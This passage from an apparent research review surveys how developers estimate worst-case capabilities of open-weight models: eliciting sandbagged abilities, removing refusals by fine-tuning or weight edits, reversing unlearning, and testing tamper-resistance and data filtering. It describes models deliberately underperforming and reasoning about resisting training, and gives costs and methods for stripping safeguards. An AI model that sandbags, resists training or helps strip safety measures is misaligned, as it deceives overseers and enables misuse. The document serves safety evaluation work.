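Tan and colleagues then tested a more precise edit on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared activations from runs where the model answered well and runs where it underperformed, which gave them a single direction separating the two. At one layer, they reset the activations along that direction to their normal value. For locks made by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the edit recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median R of 96%. It failed at every layer on circuit-broken models, because that lock changes activations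 across many layers and directions at once.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to give wrong answers. They then switched off the attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) whose links to related heads weakened most when the models underperformed. In all four models, this recovered more of the ability than switching off random heads did, and it lowered normal accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

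Both methods need examples of the same model performing well and badly. Researchers who built the lock or induced it by prompting have these examples, but a developer who only suspects that a model is underperforming may not know which runs show its full ability. Editing activations is therefore less useful for finding unknown abilities than its recovery rates suggest.

### A blind test with larger models

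A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to a real audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a red team that prepared five models and a blue team that tried to identify the sandbaggers. The red team made two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama when a password was missing. Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. Oak's "password" was the number of spaces used to indent the list of available tools. The other three models were honest, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

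The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' activations. The team classified one model correctly, suspected all three honest ones, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Prompting was especially misleading because it improved Cedar less than it improved some honest models.

In a second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained on one successful transcript from a stronger model and kept the version that improved most. This raised Cedar above its password score on every test where the team tried it, and the team correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger. The team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train on hacking exercises. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single hacking demonstration,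 which raised its score by about 35 points.

The password improved Oak by only 13 points, so R was about 2.7. The training evidently did more than remove the lock. One honest model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so a large gain after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging or show how much it was holding back. This limitation matters for investigating the model's behaviour, but much less for a release decision, since an attacker could get the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the tested task to remove any underperformance, instead of relying on detection.

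Training on one task did not always recover abilities on another. Training Oak on a demonstration of general reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score, whereas training on almost any of the tests broke Cedar's broad lock. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered no hidden abilities in either. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden abilities that way, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the tests. Removing a model's refusals therefore may not reveal all its hidden abilities.

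### What success and failure show

If a model can do a task after fine-tuning, anyone who repeats the training could produce a model with the same ability. How strongly this suggests that the original model already had the ability depends on how much the training could have taught. If training on one demonstration leads to a large gain on new problems, that is strong evidence of a latent capability. The evidence is weaker if the model was trained on thousands of documents about the subject, because it could have learned the knowledge from them.

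A failed fine-tuning trial is evidence that the ability is absent only if the demonstrations were good and close to the task, the training method suited them, and, for reinforcement learning, the model sometimes produced answers worth rewarding. Greenblatt and colleagues propose using locked models to test elicitation methods. A developer could lock a copy of its own model on a harmless task of similar difficulty and give it to the team that will run the dangerous-capability trial. If the team cannot recover the known ability, its failure on the dangerous task is weak evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

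Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a hidden ability, and its team recovers such abilities from 90% of locked copies. If the team then finds nothing in the real model, the chance falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. If the team succeeds with only 40% of locked copies, finding nothing in the real model lowers the chance to about 20%. Both figures are correct only if real hidden abilities are as easy to recover as artificial ones.

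Expert trials have a further limit for open weights. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes what a human could make a model do from what the model might do when something in ordinary use unlocks a behaviour. A trial by experts mainly tests the first. A strong model with an undiscovered trigger could pass that trial and still show the ability if a user supplied the trigger by chance.

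### Do artificial locks resemble real ones?

One objection is that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, so a lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with toy models of 18 million parameters that chained simple operations on numbers. Models that had learned the lock from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that had acquired it later. The number was still small, which partly answers the objection, but a toy model trained on one task is very different from a language model.

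The team concedes other differences. A password is a simple rule, while a real model's underperformance might depend on context in complicated ways. The locked models were also trained to give good answers with the password, which may have made the ability easier to recover. And the weak answers they imitated came from a model that was at least attempting the task, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point. In the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a member of the team called the results only "a slight update" against sandbagging being a serious problem. That seems about right for tasks with good demonstrations, but too optimistic for other tasks.

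Experiments that hide a capability by prompting are even weaker evidence. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* instructs gpt-oss-20b to underperform on olympiad mathematics and trains it on other kinds of problems. With this design, a model can recover simply because training makes it worse at following instructions, including the instruction to underperform. A model that underperformed for some other reason might not respond to the training in the same way.

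Real sandbagging could also be easier to catch. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without reasoning about it, but a model that had to work out when and how to underperform might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. Jang and colleagues' locked models did reveal their plans this way, and a second model could identify them by reading their reasoning. This check may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow such monitoring are weakening.

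Jang and colleagues gave 12 leading models, none of them trained to sandbag, virology questions along with files describing a reinforcement learning run. A judging model classified 17.9% of responses as attempts to avoid being changed by the training when the files gave the least information, and 23.3% when they gave full information. They conclude that current models can reason about this strategy but lack a natural tendency to pursue it. The 17.9% figure fits that conclusion poorly, although it depends on one model's interpretation of the others' reasoning. In a separate experiment that put the information directly in the prompt, such behaviour was rare unless the prompt also encouraged it.

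Researchers need more examples that they did not create themselves. METR's *MALT* (2025) collects transcripts of agents behaving in ways that threaten the integrity of tests, including sandbagging and exploiting flaws in the scoring. Some examples arose naturally and others came from prompting. METR built the collection to check whether its automated monitors work, but researchers cannot use transcripts alone to measure how well a model could have performed, as they can with a password.

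## Experiments that remove refusals

A model gets no credit for a test question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. A score near zero on a test of dangerous capabilities can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability but refuses to answer.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite 70 safe programs so that each contained a common database security flaw. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, refused every request and scored 0%. After the researchers removed its refusals, it succeeded with 88% of the longer programs and 97% of the shorter ones. The 3-billion-parameter model had rarely refused, and removing its refusals didn't raise its success rate, which went from 32% to 25% on the longer programs and from 50% to 48% on the shorter ones. A developer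 who looked only at the original scores would have judged the most capable model to be the safest of the three.

Refusal rates also depend on details of the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 73% of the requests about longer programs but 5% of those about shorter ones, although the instruction was essentially the same. A developer therefore can't measure the refusal rate on one set of prompts and use it to correct the score on another.

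### The first experiments

Three papers from October 2023 showed how little training it takes to remove refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran the ten-example GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested both on 330 other harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share that received a 5, the most harmful grade.

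| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

For the Llama model, the ten-example run took only five training steps. Ten examples could not have taught the models enough to answer test requests covering 11 kinds of misuse, so most of the information in their answers must have come from earlier training. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

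In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) got similar results with 100 examples and one hour of fine-tuning on one graphics processor. They tested eight models from five organisations, and the modified models still answered ordinary questions properly.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned what was then the most capable open-weight model. For less than $200, using one graphics processor, they cut its refusals from 744 to 5 out of 783 harmful requests. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 62% to 63%.

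### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. Fine-tuning may undo some of the safety training, or training the models to be helpful may conflict with training them to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further.

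Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. With 500 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 19.7% after fine-tuning, well above the original 5.5%. A company that fine-tunes an open model for customer service could therefore unintentionally publish a version with weakened refusals. A developer's central forecast, which concerns typical fine-tuners, should allow for some loss of refusals even if none of them is malicious.

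### How current open models compare

Safety training has changed since 2023, but newer models are not reliably harder to modify. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they met harmful requests.

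Every model scored at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, so larger size gave no protection. The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. One of these lowered the score under the most effective attack by 0.12, but the tamper-resistance training had already cut its MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18%.

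It is also possible to remove refusals without fine-tuning. Researchers compare a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, then edit the weights to suppress the pattern associated with refusing. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, applied several such edits to an older and a newer model from each of five pairs and tested them on 972 harmful prompts. The results for the newer models were:

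| Model | Refusals before | After the most effective edit | After the least effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 14% | 74% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 1% | 90% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84% | 11% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 4% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 18% | 74% |

One family of edits was less effective on the newer Olmo model than on its predecessor, by 37 percentage points on average, but a different kind of edit worked about equally well on both. The two generations of Mistral Small hardly differed. On Gemma-4-31B, one edit removed nearly all refusals, but an auditor who tried only the least effective edit would have concluded that they could not be removed.

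These figures have large errors. When Young repeated the search for the best settings on the two smallest models with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. Young also limited how far an edit could change the model and tried only 100 settings per search. Other people's edited copies of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B, already in circulation, refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the same prompts. The "most effective" column shows what one modest search achieved, and a determined attacker could remove more refusals.

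### What removal costs in capability

Removing refusals can also cost a model other abilities, though an attacker can usually avoid most of the loss.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge and answer quality separately in Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. It tested knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test whose questions are mostly harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to weapons. Scores ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing refusals barely changed them.

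The researchers asked the models harmless trivia questions and had another model rate the quality of their written answers. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Directly editing the weights, which the researchers could not do for the 405-billion-parameter model, had almost no effect. Lermen and colleagues measured capability with multiple-choice tests, so their unchanged MMLU score doesn't rule out a loss in the quality of written answers.

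The difference probably depends on how narrowly each method changes the model. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples teaches the model to imitate everything about them, including their style and length, and too much training on so few can overwrite other habits. A direct edit targets only the internal pattern associated with refusing. If that pattern overlaps with others the model needs, a strong edit damages those too. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) points out that mathematics is especially sensitive, because a small disturbance in one step of a calculation can make every later step wrong.

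In Young's results, the effect on capabilities depended heavily on the choice of edit. Across 42 edited models, the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. One additional edit of Gemma-4-31B lowered the average by 21.4 points, including 53 points on a coding test, and still left about 20% of refusals in place. Another edit of Gemma, one of the 42, removed nearly all refusals and lowered the average by at most 4.2 points, so more complete removal does not have to cause more damage.

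Attackers can also test several modified copies and keep the best overall. When Hossain and colleagues instead chose settings solely to make Qwen3-8B's answers as harmful as possible, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

Getting round refusals with prompts is a poor substitute for removing them. Young cites experiments in which researchers trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects, then used known prompting tricks to make them answer. Some of the tricks cut accuracy by up to 92%. A developer who relies on such prompts to estimate a model's knowledge could mistake a loss of accuracy caused by the prompt for a lack of knowledge.

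### Why refusals and ability need separate scores

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared four hosted models on chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both had an accuracy of 70% to 75%, but o1 complied with only 10% to 15% of dangerous requests, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but had an accuracy of only 45%, so removing refusals would make o1 much more dangerous than Gemini.

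One way to measure knowledge separately from refusal is to ask harmless questions on the same subject, which models rarely refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues also used the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, out of the four choices, as its answer, so they got an answer even when the model would have refused.

They then multiplied accuracy by the share of dangerous requests the model complied with, and called the result "effective dangerous capability". With refusals in place, most models complied with fewer than 5% of these requests, so the product was below 0.05 at nearly every size. After the refusals were removed, compliance reached as much as 95%, and the product grew with model size. For example, if a small model has an accuracy of 55% and a large one 85%, and both go from 4% to 95% compliance, the large model's lead on this measure grows from about 0.01 to 0.29, so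 tests with refusals in place would have hidden nearly all of it.

The product of compliance and accuracy is a useful warning but a poor measure of ability. Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options, so a model that guessed every answer and complied 95% of the time would have a product of 0.24. The two factors also come from different questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Reporting both factors makes these problems easier to see.

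Leaving refused questions out of the score can overstate a model's accuracy, because the questions it answers may be the easiest ones. For example, if a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 8 of the other 10 right, its accuracy excluding refusals is 80%, but it may have scored lower on the 90 it refused. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore advises reading accuracy excluding refusals alongside the raw accuracy and the refusal rate.

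Removing refusals can increase compliance much more than competence. Young reports that one edit tested in *Ablating Safety* (2026) raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In Young's own main experiments, an automatic judge rated only 75% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. The refusal rate also depends on how researchers count refusals. Rates found by searching for stock phrases differed from a judging model's by an average of 7 percentage points per model.

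### What to predict and what to assume

Developers can't yet forecast how many refusals a particular attack will leave, because the result varies too much with the method, the settings and chance. They don't need that forecast to make a release decision, because only the most successful attack matters. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and none of the models in these experiments is a convincing exception. A worst-case estimate should therefore assume that an attacker can remove practically all refusals with little loss of capability.

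The model's score after it stops refusing is easier to predict. On multiple-choice tests that models rarely refuse, the score before removal is a good estimate. On tests with many refusals, a developer can assume that the model would do as well on the refused questions as on those it answered. Carleo and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this assumption. The prediction in the table is the original success rate divided by the share of requests the model didn't refuse.

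| Model and programs | Refused before | Predicted success | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, longer | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion parameters, shorter | 7% | 54% | 48% |
| 7 billion parameters, longer | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| 7 billion parameters, shorter | 5% | 99% | 89% |
| 14 billion parameters, both | 100% | No prediction | 88% and 97% |

The errors are between 6 and 9 points, but only the prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model on longer programs tests the rule well, because the others involve few refusals. That prediction was too low, and it came from just 16 answers. Models may refuse the questions they know most about, which would make the rule's predictions too low. In the invented example of 200 laboratory questions, the model was right on 40% of the questions it answered, so the rule would predict 20 correct answers among the 50 it refused, but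 the true number was 26.

The rule gives no prediction for a model that refuses everything, which is when a developer most needs one. The developer then has to remove the refusals from a copy of the model and test that copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Young's searches typically took 18 to 81 minutes on one graphics processor for models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, so a developer has little reason to rely on a prediction instead.

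## Experiments that add or restore hazardous knowledge

Of all the changes that fine-tuning can make, added knowledge is the hardest to predict. It can take a model beyond what it already knows, which removing refusals cannot do. The gain depends on the attacker's documents, which the developer may never see. The developer may also be unwilling to collect similar documents for a trial, since a good training set on a dangerous subject is itself dangerous.

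How hard it is to estimate the effect of fine-tuning depends on why the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. If the developer suppressed it through unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a subject the model learned in pre-training, the developer can use the model's score from before unlearning to estimate what an attacker could restore. If the developer instead filtered the subject out of the pre-training data, there is no earlier score to use because the model never learned the subject. Some subjects fall between these cases because the filter missed a few documents or the training text mentions the subject only in passing.

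Most of the language-model experiments below measure knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, on which random guessing scores 25%.

### Unlearning and its reversal

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some unlearning methods raise the model's loss on passages about the unwanted subject, while others scramble the internal activations that those passages produce. The researchers rated each method with an unlearning score:

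U = [(W − W′) − (G − G′)] / (W − 0.25)

W and W′ are the WMDP biology scores before and after unlearning, and G and G′ are the corresponding weighted averages of three tests of general ability. A method scores 1 if it reduces the WMDP score to chance without lowering general ability. For example, erasure of language memory cut the WMDP score from 0.70 to 0.24 and general ability by about 0.033, which gives 0.427/0.45, or 0.95.

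The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with specially designed prompts or by changing the model's activations or weights. The original model scored 70%.

| Unlearning method | Unlearning score | WMDP after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
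| PullBack & proJect | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation noising (RepNoise) | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. A developer who tested only with prompts would have missed this, since prompts restored little.

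For six methods, the score after the best tampering attack was within 6 points of the original 70%. The score before unlearning is therefore a reasonable worst-case estimate for suppressed knowledge. TAR seems to be an exception, but it impaired the model's ability to write fluently. The TAR model scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original.

### How well one attack predicts another

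The researchers also tested whether a developer could run a few attacks and use the results to predict those of other attacks. They saved eight versions of the model from each method, added a TAR model published by TAR's inventors, and ran 11 attacks on all 65 models. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how much hazardous knowledge the attacks restored, so the results of different attacks overlap heavily.

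Fine-tuning gave a good indication of the danger from prompt attacks. The researchers ran one LoRA attack and one full fine-tuning attack on each of 65 models, and the better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of them. AISI contributed a prompt attack that most of the team could not see in advance, and fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 models.

Developers of open weights need to predict what fine-tuning would restore, but prompt attacks predict this much less well than fine-tuning attacks predict prompt attacks. The main factor separated the two fine-tuning attacks from the other attacks, and the two also differed considerably from each other. A developer therefore can't use prompt attacks for this estimate, and the results of one fine-tuning run are a poor guide to the results of another. All 65 models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the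 pattern may differ for other models.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

TAR was an attempt to make unlearning last. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built simulated attacks into the training itself. They began with an ordinary unlearning step, then repeated the following procedure 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
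2. Measure how much hazardous knowledge the attack recovered.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would recover less, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary text unchanged.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack and E is the average over attacks. L_TR is low when the attack has failed, L_retain is low when ordinary abilities are intact, and the two λs set the balance between them.

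The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. When they instead rewarded high entropy (predictions spread evenly over many possible tokens), the attacker's loss stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

Researchers tested the finished TAR biology model against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks raised its average WMDP score from 28.1% to 35.2%. The same attacks raised the score of a model treated with RMU from 31.2% to 64.9%. In chemistry and computer security, the TAR models' average scores after the attacks stayed below 29%. However, TAR reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 points across the three models.

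### The re-test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested the published TAR biology model and a RepNoise model that its inventors had trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. They used the kinds of attack that the inventors had claimed the models could withstand, but changed small details.

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the score to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the original model's score. The original RepNoise code fed in the training examples in the same order every time, so Qi and colleagues also tested it with the examples shuffled. At two of the three learning rates, the best of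 five shuffled runs made the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

**Training software.** Replacing the inventors' own training code with a widely used public trainer made the attacks more reliable against both defences.

TAR made gradients enormous in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, then lowered it. With this change, the attack restored most of the knowledge every time.

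An earlier version of the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP in the standard prompt format, before any attack. It scored above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the answers from the full response. A later version fixed this, but it also reacted badly to harmless biology questions.

**Unrelated data.** Fine-tuning the TAR model on harmless biology text, which the unlearning was not meant to affect, also restored most of its WMDP score. RepNoise lost much of its effect after training on 100 harmless examples. This data contained none of the hazardous material, so the defences had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

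### What a few attacks can show

The re-test shows how far a developer's own trials can underestimate the worst case. Suppose an attack succeeds with 30% of random seeds. An attacker can keep trying seeds until one works, but a developer who runs the attack once has a 70% chance of recording a failure, and one who runs it five times has a 17% chance of recording only failures.

Averaging results across attacks can hide a safeguard's failure. If 22 attacks leave the score at 28% and four restore it to 70%, the average is 34.5%, although the safeguard has failed. A large number of attacks can also make the testing look more thorough than it was. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. The inventors' own results showed that a LoRA attack largely broke the defence, but the average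 obscured this.

The same caution applies to the other trials described so far, including METR's small gain from improving an agent and the reinforcement learning runs that failed to unlock hidden abilities. A developer should repeat each attack with several seeds, vary the data and schedule, and report the highest score. Studying why an attack fails may be more useful than running more attacks of the same kind. Qi and colleagues found their most reliable attack by noticing and correcting the unstable first steps.

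Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is sensitive to the kinds of attack used in its training, and that it is weaker against LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates. They reply that developers can patch such weaknesses, and demonstrate one patch. They have also narrowed their claim from resisting 5,000 steps, as quoted by Qi and colleagues, to resisting "hundreds" in a later version of the paper. Qi and colleagues accept that these defences may still require more resources from attackers, and suggest certifying them as safe makers certify safes, against a fixed set of tools for a fixed time.

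However, patching works only until release. A certificate that covers only limited attacks would still be useful for a central forecast, since most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to break it.

Independent tests of later defences have not been much more encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that the best post-training defences withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning in such tests. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) bypassed recent defences without fine-tuning, using simple, well-known attacks that raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

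### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the pre-training data has held up much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about hazardous biology. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The strictest version removed all of these. A more selective version used a small classifier to identify and keep harmless documents among those flagged in the final part of the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

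It was hard to test whether the models lacked hazardous knowledge, because a model can do well on the standard WMDP biology test without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it.

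The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's collection of about 24,000 biology papers. They did two runs with LoRA and two with full fine-tuning, and each run went through the collection twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, though it was more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

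Developers can use that last comparison as a quick check on whether a safeguard has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. If training on unrelated text restores the model's score on a subject, the model still had the knowledge. If the score stays low, the knowledge is more likely to be missing, and an attacker would need to supply it.

The attack was inexpensive, however. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such run costs about $50. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on safeguards for biology models, puts the cost at about $200, which is closer to the price of all four runs.

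O'Brien and colleagues think that data will be a bigger obstacle than computing power. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise to assemble. Their attack did not face this obstacle because they could download a collection that closely matched the test. A model might learn less from 305 million tokens of poorer data, or more from better data. Forecasters most need to know how much data quality changes the result, which is unknown.

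In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues wrote false documents about hazardous biology, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. False text should not teach correct answers, so the team suspects that the models became familiar enough with biology to guess better. Some of the score gain measured after a real attack could also come from better guessing rather than from hazardous knowledge.

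### When the prompt supplies the information

An attacker may be able to supply hazardous knowledge in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put them to models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the summary. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using it, so combining circuit breaking with filtering covered the weaknesses of both methods. But no combination withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary.

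It is debatable whether this makes filtering much less useful. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That seems right for isolated facts but is less convincing for long tasks, where someone has to know what to look for and recognise which results matter. Human experts search their own subject better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models also search better in subjects they know. A developer should therefore test a filtered model with and without reference material.

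Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably keep knowledge of a whole scientific field out of a model, but does less against narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. A general tendency does not depend on precise facts, so there is no small set of documents to remove. Casper and colleagues also mention that one filter made no useful difference to gpt-oss.

### Filtering in larger models

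Larger models learn more from each example, so they might learn a filtered subject from the few examples that remain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on documents chosen to be in English but which still learned some basic French from the phrases quoted in them.

Rathi and Radford tried to deal with such scraps by filtering individual tokens as well as whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering worked better on larger models. With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. With token filtering, it did only as well as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. The model scored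 near chance on medical exams and withstood fine-tuning about ten times as well as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. Maiwald and colleagues report that a separate study found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

This is only partly good news for a developer, because if filtering leaves a larger model further behind its unfiltered equivalent, an attacker who restores the knowledge also gains more. The forecast depends on whether restoring it takes more resources as models grow.

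The first evidence on this question came from Evo 2, a biology model with 40 billion parameters that predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. In 2025, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded genomes and improved several abilities that could be misused. However, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The experiment therefore showed that fine-tuning could improve these abilities, but not how much of the loss from filtering it reversed.

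Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison using smaller models that predict protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with viral proteins in the training data and with them filtered out. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind on viral proteins but kept up on others. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models gained 36% as much from growing to full size as the unfiltered models did for viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins.

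One family of viruses accounted for most of the average loss, and for some other families the filtered 3-billion-parameter model predicted mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one. A filter can therefore look effective on average but do very little against a particular hazard.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins. At every model size, this brought performance on viral proteins back to that of the unfiltered models or very close to it. The table shows how much computation was needed for full recovery, in exaFLOPs (units of 10¹⁸ calculations).

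| Model size | To recover sequence prediction | To recover mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

Recovery cost between $47 and $79 in the most expensive case. That case used less than half a percent of the computing used for pre-training, by the usual approximation of six calculations per parameter per token. Recovery slightly worsened predictions for other proteins, but in the 650-million-parameter models this loss was less than a tenth of the gain.

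These figures make a rough extrapolation possible. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* proposes the formula

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)^k

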